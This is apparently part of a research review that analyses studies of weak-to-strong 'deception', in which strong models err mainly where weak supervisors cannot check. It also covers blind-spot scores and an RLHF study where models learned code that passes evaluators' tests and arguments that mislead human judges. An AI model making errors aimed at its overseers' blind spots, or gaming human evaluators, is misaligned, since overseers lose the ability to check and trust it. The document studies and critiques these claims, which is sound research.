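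A student can get a very high score just by learning the labels it was given. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a student copies its supervisor perfectly, and the supervisor gets 200 pairs wrong that the ceiling gets right. All 200 count as weak-unknown. If the ceiling is confident about 180 of them, the absolute score is 180/200, or 0.9. A more capable ceiling would be confident about more of them, so the score would also rise with capability.

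Ordinary failures of weak-to-strong generalization would therefore be expected to produce high absolute scores. Yang and colleagues say they cannot fully separate these failures from active deception, so they base their main analysis on students with a conflicting objective.

The absolute score is more useful for comparing students. With the strong ceiling again as the reference, students under the implicit conflict had higher scores than students without a conflict. Both groups had trained on the same weak labels, so wrong labels alone can't explain the difference. The difference has to come from the helpfulness training, either from the competing objective or from the 4,000 extra pairs that came with it.

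### Attempts to lower the score

Students may learn where their supervisor is unreliable from its mix of right and wrong labels. If so, removing the wrong labels should help. Yang and colleagues tested this by discarding every training pair for which the supervisor gave the correct answer a probability below 0.75, so the student trained only on correct, confident labels. They cut the helpfulness data to the same number of pairs to keep the balance between the objectives.

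This test used only the implicit conflict. The explicit conflict would have almost disappeared, because its extra term applies only to training pairs the student gets wrong, and a strong student would rarely get such easy pairs wrong.

The filter did not solve the problem, and scores stayed similar. This counts against the idea that students need to see the supervisor's mistakes. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student might instead infer what its supervisor knows from how many examples the supervisor provides on each subject.

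The losses could persist for a more ordinary reason, without the student inferring anything about its supervisor. The filter removes the wrong labels, but it also removes all harmlessness training on the kinds of cases the supervisor doesn't know. The student has to generalize from easy cases to these harder ones, while the helpfulness data still trains it toward a different objective.

Developers also couldn't use the filter in practice, because they would need the correct labels to know which of the supervisor's labels to discard. Without the correct labels, they could only keep the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, including any that were wrong.

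A second method, which the researchers tested on reward models, doesn't need the correct labels. It multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight that depends on the supervisor's confidence:

$$\text{weight} = |2M_w(x) - 1|$$

Here $M_w(x)$ is again the weak supervisor's probability for the correct answer. A label of 0.55 gets a weight of 0.1 and a label of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.9, so the student learns mostly from confident labels. But a label of 0.05, a confident mistake, also gets a weight of 0.9. The method had only a limited effect on the deception score.

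The third method helped more. The weak supervisor trains a model of intermediate capability, and that model then supervises the strong student. Burns and colleagues had already found that intermediate models can improve weak-to-strong generalization. In this version, Mistral-7B was always the final student, and the procedure had three steps.

1. The weak supervisor learns from the correct labels on the first set of 4,000 pairs and then labels the second set.
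2. The intermediate model trains on those weak labels and then labels the first set again, without using the correct labels.
3. Mistral-7B trains on the intermediate model's labels together with the helpfulness data.

The supervisors ranged from GPT-2-Large to OPT-6.7B, and the researchers tried every model between each supervisor and Mistral-7B as the intermediate. Using an intermediate model consistently lowered the deception score, and it also improved accuracy. Yang and colleagues think this is because the intermediate model's knowledge covers some of the cases that the weak supervisor's doesn't. But the deception scores did not fall to zero, and the researchers describe the method's effectiveness as limited.

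Even this partial success is hard to interpret, because the researchers calculated every score using the original weak supervisor's areas of knowledge, including when the intermediate model supervised Mistral-7B. The lower scores show that fewer of the losses fell where the original supervisor lacked knowledge. Some of the losses may have moved to cases that the intermediate model couldn't judge, but the scores don't measure that.

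The conflicting objective also appears only in step 3, so the intermediate model is trained without it. If that model had been trained under the same pressure toward helpfulness, its labels for Mistral-7B could have contained the same kind of mistakes.

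## Whether the student aims at what its supervisor cannot check

When another objective competes with harmlessness, many of the student's losses fall where the strong model knows the answer and the weak supervisor doesn't. Two different processes could produce this pattern, and both would give the same deception score. The student might work out where its supervisor is unreliable and misbehave there on purpose. Or training might overturn whichever answers have the least support, and answers get little support when the supervisor is unsure.

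### The case for inference

Yang and colleagues suggest that the student infers where its supervisor's knowledge ends, and gives up harmlessness beyond that point when another objective competes with it. The student could infer this from the supervisor's confidence, the supervisor's mix of right and wrong choices, or the number of examples the supervisor provides on each subject.

This is not far-fetched, since a student can learn its supervisor's mistakes when they follow a pattern, as Burns and colleagues showed.

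The other part of the case is that the deception score grew faster than the strong-known, weak-unknown area. Yang and colleagues also plotted the lost answers by how confident the two models trained on correct labels were about them. As the student became more capable, the losses shifted steadily toward the strong-known, weak-unknown area. Their ethics statement describes students as "intentionally producing misaligned behaviors" where the supervisor lacks knowledge.

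In an appendix to the same paper, Yang and colleagues compare the effect to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the reward's designers didn't want. In both cases, the model does well on what its teacher can judge and badly on what the teacher can't. They note that research on reward hacking usually compares two qualities, such as style and following instructions, while they compare two areas of knowledge within one objective. Reward hacking doesn't require a plan, since training reinforces whatever happens to score well, and the same could be true of this effect.

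### What the explicit conflict does to an unsure label

The explicit conflict is simple enough to solve by hand for a single training pair. The calculation below uses only Yang and colleagues' loss function, but it is not from their paper.

Suppose the weak supervisor's soft label gives the harmless answer a probability of $q$, and the student currently gives it $p$. While $p$ is below 0.5, both terms of the loss apply, and together they are

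$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1 - q + \alpha)\log(1-p)$$

The conflict has the same effect as adding $\alpha$ to the label's support for the harmful answer. This loss is smallest at

$$p = \frac{q}{1+\alpha}$$

If that value is below 0.5, a student that starts on the wrong side settles there and stays wrong. This happens exactly when

$$q < \frac{1+\alpha}{2}$$

In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the boundary is 0.75. That is also the threshold below which a pair counts as unknown to the supervisor. The match looks like a coincidence, since $\alpha$ could have had another value, but it means this loss separates the supervisor's "known" pairs from its "unknown" ones without any contribution from the student.

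For example, suppose the supervisor gives the harmless answer a probability of 0.6. A student that starts below 0.5 settles at 0.6/1.5, or 0.40, and still answers wrongly. With a label of 0.9, the formula gives 0.60, so the loss keeps falling until the student crosses 0.5. The added term then switches off, and the student moves to 0.9. The table shows where a student would settle for a range of labels.

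| Supervisor's label | Without the conflict | With the conflict, starting wrong | With the conflict, starting right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 (wrong) | 0.27 (wrong) | 0.27 (wrong) |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 (wrong) | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.47 (wrong) | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The added term turns a right answer into a wrong one only when the supervisor's label gives the right answer a probability between 0.5 and 0.75. On these pairs the supervisor leans the right way but isn't sure, so they all count as weak-unknown. If the strong ceiling is confident about such a pair, losing it counts as weak-to-strong deception. Yet the added term depends only on the correct answer and the student's own probability, not on the supervisor's confidence. These pairs are the ones lost because an unsure label counteracts the added term less than a confident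 one does.

The student will probably tend to lose answers where the supervisor is unsure, without a sharp cutoff at 0.75. It goes through the training data only once, which is too little to fit any single pair exactly, and its answers all depend on the same parameters, so changing one affects others. Most importantly, the deception score comes from test pairs, which are not used to train the student. The result carries over only to the extent that the student treats a test pair like the training pairs it resembles. If the student can't distinguish the pairs in a group and gives them all the same probability, the formula still holds, with $q$ as the group's average label.

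Researchers could test the formula by raising $\alpha$ to 0.8. According to the formula, the boundary would move to 0.9, and students would start to lose answers that the supervisor knows. A student trying to avoid its supervisor's notice would have a reason to avoid getting those questions wrong. The existing comparison between $\alpha$ values of 0.25 and 0.5 can't settle this, because it used preference training with hard labels.

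### Why hard labels don't remove the problem

In preference training, the supervisor provides only its choice of answer. If it mistakenly chooses the harmful answer, the loss added for the explicit conflict trains the student in the same direction, so the total weight behind that answer rises from 1 to 1.5 while the student favors it. If the supervisor correctly chooses the harmless answer, the added loss opposes that choice with half the weight of the supervisor's label.

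Reinforcing these wrong labels can add to the conflict tax, even though a student that has learned a wrong label would be wrong without the conflict too. Weak-to-strong generalization relies on students sometimes getting the right answer despite a wrong label, and the extra weight makes that harder. This happens only on pairs where the supervisor is wrong, which are weak-unknown by definition.

The value 0.75 also reappears. Take a group of similar pairs that the student can't tell apart, and let $c$ be the share that the supervisor labels correctly. When the student only slightly favors the harmful answers, each label pushes it about equally hard in one direction or the other. The net push toward the harmless answers is then proportional to

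$$c - (1-c) - \alpha$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the net push with the conflict is positive only if $c$ is above 0.75. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the net push is +0.2 without the conflict and −0.3 with it. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, it is positive in both cases.

The proportion of right labels can act like the probability on a soft label, which would explain why the effect survived the switch to hard labels. In this account, the student responds to the supervisor's reliability only in that it learns less from mixed labels than from consistent ones. The student doesn't need a separate concept of a supervisor with limits.

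### Helpfulness and the least certain answers

The implicit conflict has no term that rewards harmful answers, so it needs a different explanation. Helpfulness training changes the student's scores on the harmlessness pairs by varying amounts. An answer becomes wrong if the change is larger than the margin by which the student had it right.

On the question about stealing electricity, for example, the student lost the harmless answer under the conflict because it had only barely favored that answer without it. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is a convenient measure of this margin and is zero at a probability of 0.5. The student's probability for the harmless answer was 0.53 without the conflict and 0.30 with it, so its log-odds fell from 0.12 to −0.85. The same drop in log-odds would have reduced a probability of 0.95 only to 0.88.

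A pair can therefore be strong-known and still be one of the student's most fragile answers, because "strong-known" reflects only the strong ceiling's confidence.

With soft labels, training gives up an answer more easily when the supervisor is unsure of it. If the label is 0.6, moving the student from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the supervisor's part of the loss by about 0.08. If the label is 0.95, moving the student from 0.95 to 0.4 raises it by about 0.70. Training reduces the total loss on harmlessness and helpfulness, so where the two compete, it will tend to sacrifice the answers whose loss raises the total least. Yang and colleagues describe the student as prioritizing these sacrifices, but the optimization can do this without the student representing its supervisor at all.

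Plenty of evidence shows that disturbances that cannot have an aim overturn uncertain answers first. Much of it comes from quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) rounded the weights of reward models to 4 bits and counted how many of their preferences reversed. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, 89% to 100% of the reversals were on pairs whose original scores differed by less than twice the typical size of the rounding noise. With one common method, only a quarter of the smallest model's decisions and 7% of the largest model's were in this range.

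Models that choose between several answers behave similarly. In one model tested in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), the least certain 16.3% of questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed answers, depending on the quantization method. In a larger model, the least certain 17.7% accounted for 79% to 99%. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had already reported that compression mostly changes answers when the top two options are close. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested language models on altered French text and reported the same effect from small edits to the input.

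Some of this is arithmetic. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves, for image classifiers, that a disturbance can change an answer only if the original margin is no larger than the change in the scores. Uncertain answers still may not flip first, because the scores may change much more for some answers than for others. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found this limit when it compared ways of converting models to run on small devices. Margins predicted which answers would change if the conversion left accuracy intact, but not if it badly damaged the model.

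Further training also differs from rounding because it pushes a model in a particular direction. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024), the closest comparison, fine-tuned models on random labels to make them forget a task. The models' earlier confidence in the correct responses partly predicted how much they forgot. Earlier confidence would probably partly predict the effects of helpfulness training too. This expectation would apply best to the reward models, most of which remained accurate, and less well to the preference-trained students that did worse than their supervisors.

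### A baseline for blind flipping

If fragile answers flip first, we would expect a positive deception score even from a student that does not take its supervisor into account. The useful comparison is with the score from a process that has no information about the supervisor.

In the earlier example, 200 answers turned wrong, 70 of them in the strong-known, weak-unknown area, for a score of 0.35. Suppose this area holds 25% of the answers that the student got right without the conflict, which are the only ones that could turn wrong. If the 200 were a random sample of those answers, about 50 would be in the area, and the score would be 0.25. Chance would rarely move that count by more than about 12, so 70 is clearly too many if every right answer was equally likely to turn wrong.

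But such a process isn't a realistic baseline, because it would overturn an answer to which the student gives a probability of 0.99 as readily as one at 0.51. Suppose instead that helpfulness training can only overturn answers with a probability below 0.7, and that 35% of those are in the area. If 200 of them were picked at random, about 70 would be in the area. The score would then be 0.35 without any targeting beyond the student's own uncertainty.

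In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a review of research on whether AI systems scheme, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that perfect behavior is not an adequate null hypothesis, since randomness in a model's inputs and outputs produces some bad behavior without any bad intent. The same objection applies to comparing the deception score with zero. One of their examples is a study of models that cheat at chess, which counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although a model that plays badly also makes unexpected moves.

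The quantization results show how far from zero a blind process can score. When Shewale and colleagues rounded the weights of a reward model with 1 billion parameters, its accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points, but 119 of its 2,985 decisions changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. The conflict tax counts only changes from right to wrong, so it would record 60 losses. If even one of those losses fell in some supervisor's strong-known, weak-unknown area, the deception score would be positive, so rounding would count as deception.

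### The growth comparison and the failed filter

The growth comparison is better evidence than a positive score alone because it accounts for the size of the area. For the implicit conflict, though, its results fit blind flipping quite well. For all three students that GPT-2-XL supervised, the area's share of the test was about 0.43 times the deception score.

One simple explanation for the near-constant ratio is that the losses are spread evenly over a fixed 43% of the test that includes the whole area, which would produce almost exactly the observed scores. The pairs that GPT-2-XL doesn't know are an obvious candidate for that 43%, since they are the same for all three students. A more capable student would then lose answers from the same set as a less capable one, but its ceiling would know more of them, so more of the losses would count as deception. The close fit could be luck, but the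 scores can be explained without assuming that stronger students are more inclined to deceive.

The explicit conflict is harder to explain this way, because the damage did become more concentrated there as the student improved. This is the strongest evidence for Yang and colleagues' interpretation. But the added loss applies only while a student favors the harmful answer. A more capable student probably corrects itself sooner on pairs with reliable labels, so more of the added loss would come from pairs with unreliable labels, and the damage would concentrate there. Researchers could easily check this conjecture by recording which pairs activate the added loss during training.

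The filter's failure doesn't show which of the two accounts is correct. Once the inference hypothesis allows students to use the number of examples on each subject, it predicts much the same results as the simpler account. A student can infer something about its supervisor from the small number of examples on a subject, but having few examples also leaves it less certain of its answers. Changing the number of examples on a subject would therefore shift the losses under either account.

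If uncertainty is the cause, it is also unsurprising that weighting the labels by confidence has a limited effect. The loss on a label of 0.6 is smallest when the student predicts 0.6, even if the label has a small weight. The small weight only reduces the label's influence on the student, so the label does less to counteract helpfulness training.

### What deception would require

Yang and colleagues use "deception" for a pattern of errors, but most definitions require more than that. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. The paper distinguishes this from simpler kinds of deception, using a framework from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body, which it can't change. A dog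 that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would act differently if the opponent seemed likely to recognize the bluff.

Smith and colleagues discuss an AI system that closely parallels the strong student. Researchers trained it to summarize loan applications on data that rewarded favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalize. It might have planned this, or it might just have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow setting, but that the only way to find out is to investigate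 further.

Students in the main experiment have even less information to plan with. The training pairs contain a user's prompt and two answers, with no description of who labeled them. The supervisor produces all its labels before the student's training starts and never sees what the student does. The loss grows when the student moves away from a confident label, but there is no separate punishment for getting caught.

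Some researchers prefer to define deception without mentioning intent. *AI Deception* (2025) requires only that a system's signals systematically cause false beliefs that change what the receiver does, to the system's benefit. This definition makes deception easier to measure, but the main experiment doesn't meet it either, because the weak supervisor forms no belief about the student and takes no action afterward. A developer who relied on the supervisor to check a real assistant could be misled in this way, but the experiment doesn't include that step.

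*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, also avoids claims about intent. It counts behavior as deception only if the agent tells the user something materially misleading about the task or what the agent did, and it explicitly excludes task failure alone. A reward model that ranks two answers wrongly would not meet this definition.

"Selective error" is a better term for what Yang and colleagues measured, because it means only that mistakes are more common where the supervisor can't check, whatever the cause. Selective error is still a serious problem for weak supervision, because the harmful answers would be just as hard to find. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Better labels or more training might fix a student that is merely uncertain, but a student that was tracking its supervisor's limits could adapt to both.

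### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct control would replace the 4,000 helpfulness pairs with 4,000 pairs about something unrelated to harm, such as grammar, and adjust the training until the same number of harmlessness answers turned wrong. If the deception score stayed the same, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness would have no special role in where the losses fall. This control would also equalize the amount of training data, which is currently twice as large for the student with a conflict. An even simpler control would repeat the training without a conflict, using a different random seed, to measure how high the score is by chance alone.

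Researchers could also compare how often weak-known and weak-unknown pairs turn wrong when the student's certainty is matched, for example among strong-known pairs to which the no-conflict student gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.65. If the rates were equal, the student's own uncertainty would explain the pattern. If the weak-unknown pairs turned wrong more often, something else about the supervisor would matter. This test suits the implicit conflict better, because the explicit loss treats confident and unsure labels differently regardless of the student's certainty.

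Neither test would establish intent. That requires changing only what the student believes about its supervisor, an approach Smith and colleagues recommend for AI systems in general. In the weak-to-strong setting, researchers could keep every label the same and vary a short description in the prompt. One group of students would read that the supervisor understands chemistry but can't judge financial fraud, and another group would read the reverse. If the harmful answers moved to whichever subject the supervisor supposedly couldn't judge, that would be evidence that the student's mistakes depend on what it believes about the supervisor.

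A negative result would be less informative, because the student might have ignored the description. The GPT-2 and OPT students probably couldn't use such a description, so the experiment would need a student at least as capable as LLaMA-3-70B. The description would also have to be worded neutrally. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the models in a well-known study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, were told to give wrong answers, so the results might show only that models follow instructions. Smith and colleagues add that a model may respond to a suggestive prompt by playing a role, or may come to believe the prompt's claims.

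No published critique seems to have run such tests on the main experiment. The closest dispute is about another ICLR 2025 paper, which claimed that RLHF can unintentionally teach language models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025) reviews that paper's code and experiments and argues that flaws in the setup may account for many of the findings. The critics acknowledge in the full post that their evidence is not comprehensive.

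Finally, researchers could test whether the student represents what its supervisor knows by training a linear probe to predict, from the student's internal activity, whether the supervisor will label a pair correctly. Success wouldn't mean much on its own, since the probe might only detect difficulty, and questions that are difficult for one model tend to be difficult for the other. The probe would have to work on pairs that the student finds equally hard, and work better after weak training than before. Researchers would then need to alter the representation and see whether the losses moved. If they didn't, the student would have information about its supervisor's limits, as the inference hypothesis holds, but there would be no evidence that it used this information to choose where to misbehave.

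## Confident errors in blind spots without a planted conflict

Yang and colleagues based their main analysis on students to which they had added a competing objective. A student might also go wrong where its supervisor can't check it, even without an added objective. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in students trained only on a weak supervisor's harmlessness labels.

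### Counting confident errors

The measure starts from a confidence score, which is the probability a model gives to the answer that human labelers preferred. Osooli and colleagues calculate it from the average log-probability of each answer's tokens, much as Yang and colleagues did for SimPO. Write $C_s$ for the strong student's confidence, $C_w$ for the weak supervisor's, and $\tau$ for a threshold. The score, which the paper calls blind-spot deception, is

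$$\text{blind-spot score} = \frac{\text{errors with } C_s < 0.5 - \tau \text{ and } |C_w - 0.5| < \tau}{\text{all of the strong student's errors}}$$

At the main threshold of 0.25, an error counts if the student's confidence in the right answer is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. A blind spot in this study is therefore a pair on which the supervisor is unsure. This definition excludes pairs on which the supervisor is confidently wrong, which Yang and colleagues include in their weak-unknown areas.

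The deception score counts only the errors that a conflict adds, so it needs a student with the conflict, a student without it, and a strong ceiling. The blind-spot score needs only the supervisor, one student and a labeled test set, which makes it much easier to use on a real system. The price is that nothing in it shows whether the student could have known better. A confident error may simply be ignorance. (Yang and colleagues' absolute deception score also does without a conflict, but it compares the student with a strong ceiling.)

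A single pair can count toward one score but not the other. On the question about stealing electricity, the conflict lowered Mistral-7B's probability for the harmless answer from 0.53 to 0.30. This drop adds to the deception score, but 0.30 isn't low enough to count as a confident error under the blind-spot score.

### Four ways to train the two models

The weak supervisor was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the strong student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Meta had already trained both as assistants, unlike the base models in most of the earlier experiments, so the student may have had preferences from that training even though nobody planted any.

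Osooli and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the harmless part of HH-RLHF and 15,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs labeled for safety. They split each group into three sets of 5,000: one with human labels for training the weak supervisor, one for the supervisor to label, and one for testing.

Each model was trained with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which gives four pipelines. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains only on the preferred answers, not the rejected ones. In reinforcement learning, it trains with PPO against a reward model, and the strong student's reward model is trained on the weak supervisor's labels. Yang and colleagues left this kind of online training to future work, though their setup included a conflicting objective and this one does not.

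The weak supervisor labeled each pair by picking the better answer when prompted, but its confidence score comes from the probabilities of the answers themselves. A model can be unsure by one measure but not the other, so the pairs that count as blind spots may not be the pairs on which its labels were unreliable.

### Results and the reversal between datasets

At a threshold of 0.25, the blind-spot score ranged from 0.002 to 0.457. The broader score in the last column adds errors where the weak supervisor was also confidently wrong.

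| Dataset | Weak supervisor's training | Strong student's training | Errors on 5,000 pairs | Blind-spot score | Broader score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | supervised | supervised | 2,494 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | supervised | reinforcement | 2,513 | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | reinforcement | supervised | 2,498 | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | reinforcement | reinforcement | 2,339 | 0.457 | 0.486 |
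| HH-RLHF | supervised | supervised | 2,491 | 0.023 | 0.138 |
| HH-RLHF | supervised | reinforcement | 2,802 | 0.162 | 0.238 |
| HH-RLHF | reinforcement | supervised | 2,500 | 0.040 | 0.132 |
| HH-RLHF | reinforcement | reinforcement | 2,722 | 0.073 | 0.300 |

The lowest score corresponds to about 5 errors and the highest to about 1,070, or a fifth of the whole test. On both datasets, students trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than students given supervised training with the same supervisor.

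However, guessing would produce about 2,500 errors, and five of the eight students were within 13 of that number. The best student was right 53% of the time and the worst 44%. The experiment therefore found no clear case of a student that generalized well overall but failed in its supervisor's blind spots. This doesn't mean that the students would make unsafe assistants, because neither kind of training directly teaches a model to give the better of two existing answers a higher probability.

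The effect of the weak supervisor's training reversed between the datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, students trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.457 when the supervisor was also trained that way and 0.019 when it was trained with supervised learning (higher is worse). On HH-RLHF, they scored 0.073 with the first kind of supervisor and 0.162 with the second. The order on each dataset was the same at every threshold the researchers tried, from 0.10 to 0.49. They conclude that the supervisor's training changes where its blind spots are.

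On HH-RLHF, the broader score shows that the student with the reinforcement-trained supervisor had the larger share of confident errors, 0.300 compared with 0.238. Its supervisor was also confidently wrong on about three quarters of those errors, compared with about a third for the supervisor trained with supervised learning. The first student therefore mostly inherited its confident errors, while the second made more of its own. The paper's variances and covariances fit this, since they imply a correlation between student and supervisor confidence of about 0.89 in the first case and 0.52 in the second.

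Separating inherited errors from new ones helps find their cause, but a low blind-spot score isn't necessarily good. A supervisor that is confidently wrong will approve the student's error, which is arguably worse than being unsure about it.

### Strong-model variance as a warning sign

Osooli and colleagues wanted a signal that would predict high blind-spot scores. They start from a limit much like Yao and colleagues' inequality. If $R_w$ is the supervisor's average squared error, $R_s$ the student's, and $M$ their average squared disagreement, then

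$$R_s \le \big(\sqrt{R_w} + \sqrt{M}\big)^2$$

The disagreement can be broken into parts. With $r_s$ and $r_w$ for the two models' reward estimates and bars for their averages,

$$M = (\bar r_s - \bar r_w)^2 + \text{Var}(r_s) + \text{Var}(r_w) - 2\,\text{Cov}(r_s, r_w)$$

The strong-model variance, $\text{Var}(r_s)$, measures how widely the student's estimates are spread. For a given covariance, a larger variance raises the possible error. Some of the pipelines have no reward model for the final policy, so the researchers used confidence scores instead and estimated each term from three rounds of relabeling. They also used the weak supervisor's confidence in the human-preferred answer in place of the true reward, so the calculated limit is not guaranteed to hold for real errors.

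Strong-model variance tracked the blind-spot score best of the quantities compared. Its rank correlation with the score across the eight settings was 0.929, versus 0.833 for the calculated limit and 0.595 for the covariance. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the settings in the same order. The orders by variance and by score differ only by three swaps between neighbors. Without the extreme setting (reinforcement learning for both models on PKU-SafeRLHF), the correlation was still 0.893.

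Much of this relationship may result from how the score is defined. A student whose confidence stays close to 0.5 can't make many errors with a confidence below 0.25, whatever its supervisor knows. If a student's confidence is unrelated to the right answer and follows a bell curve around 0.5 with the reported variance, that variance alone determines the share of its errors with a confidence below 0.25. This calculation isn't in the paper, but its results are close to the broader scores.

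| Dataset and training (supervisor, student) | Strong-model variance | Share of confident errors expected from variance alone | Reported broader score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF: supervised, supervised | 0.014 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: supervised, reinforcement | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: reinforcement, supervised | 0.014 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: reinforcement, reinforcement | 0.088 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
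| HH-RLHF: supervised, supervised | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| HH-RLHF: supervised, reinforcement | 0.041 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| HH-RLHF: reinforcement, supervised | 0.025 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| HH-RLHF: reinforcement, reinforcement | 0.050 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The rank correlation between variance and the broader score was 1.000. This is unsurprising, because a student that guessed with varying confidence would have produced almost the same numbers.

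The calculation treats the variance as the spread of confidence across test pairs, though Osooli and colleagues caution that the two are different quantities. They report the spread separately, but the printed values don't fit the calculation, since the largest belongs to the student with the lowest blind-spot score. Reversing the order of the four pipelines within each dataset makes the squared spreads closely match the variances, so the rows were probably printed in the wrong order.

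Variance doesn't establish whether the supervisor shares a confident error, and the HH-RLHF reversal shows that this matters. The researchers cite the reversal as evidence that variance isn't the whole explanation.

Eight settings are too few for a firm conclusion, and Osooli and colleagues call the result exploratory for that reason. They note that it covers only Llama models and harmlessness data. Without the extreme setting, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.4 to nearly 1. The settings also aren't independent, because they share two models, two datasets and some weak supervisors. A version of the abstract on Microsoft's website calls variance the "strongest empirical predictor" of deception, but the full paper's wording, "associated with", is safer.

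They also did not test the remedies they suggest, which are penalizing widely spread confidence, stopping training early, and choosing the version of a model with the lowest variance. Any of these could lower the blind-spot score by making the student less confident, without correcting any wrong answers, so a useful test would also have to measure accuracy.

### When the weak supervisors are people

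In an earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used people as the supervisors and asked them to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. PGR can't be calculated because the study had no strong ceiling, but the researchers knew the right answers and could count the errors that people missed.

The first task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The second task was APPS, a set of programming problems. A model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote solutions in Python, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

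The researchers then trained both models with PPO on rewards meant to imitate human approval. For QuALITY, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on preferences from the public site Chatbot Arena. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule after a pilot in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's correlation with human judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments.

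The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with experience in Python, who had ten minutes and could run the programs. They didn't know which model had produced an answer. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that they accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
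|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. Evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so the rise in approval wasn't simply due to less effort.

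On the programming task, the wrong programs that the model wrote after RLHF often passed every test that an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. The earlier model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. In one example, the later program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier program.

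Training on the correct answers instead of imitated approval made the models more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This control suggests that the gap between approval and correctness caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but the detector did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. A method that catches planted misbehavior may therefore fail to catch misbehavior that arises from training for approval.

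### What later studies report

The QuALITY results have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the reward models never saw the passage a question was about, so they could reward a plausible argument without being able to check it. The code also cut the passage given to the model being trained to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In the critics' reruns, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

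They then repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages, the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompt must therefore have made a difference too, which counts against their claim that missing text was entirely responsible.

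The original researchers respond to the critique in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, where their reply also appears. They argue that the missing passages are realistic because people with limited time can't check a long text for every answer. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs.

Using a supervisor that can't check the passage is reasonable, because weak-to-strong research is about that situation. But the student's copy was cut too, and a student that hasn't seen the relevant text doesn't know the answer either, so the QuALITY models mostly learned to argue well for guesses. This can mislead people, but it isn't a case of a capable student going wrong where only its supervisor lacks knowledge.

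The case against the programming result is weaker. The critics found that 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs couldn't exceed 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat the human study for either task.

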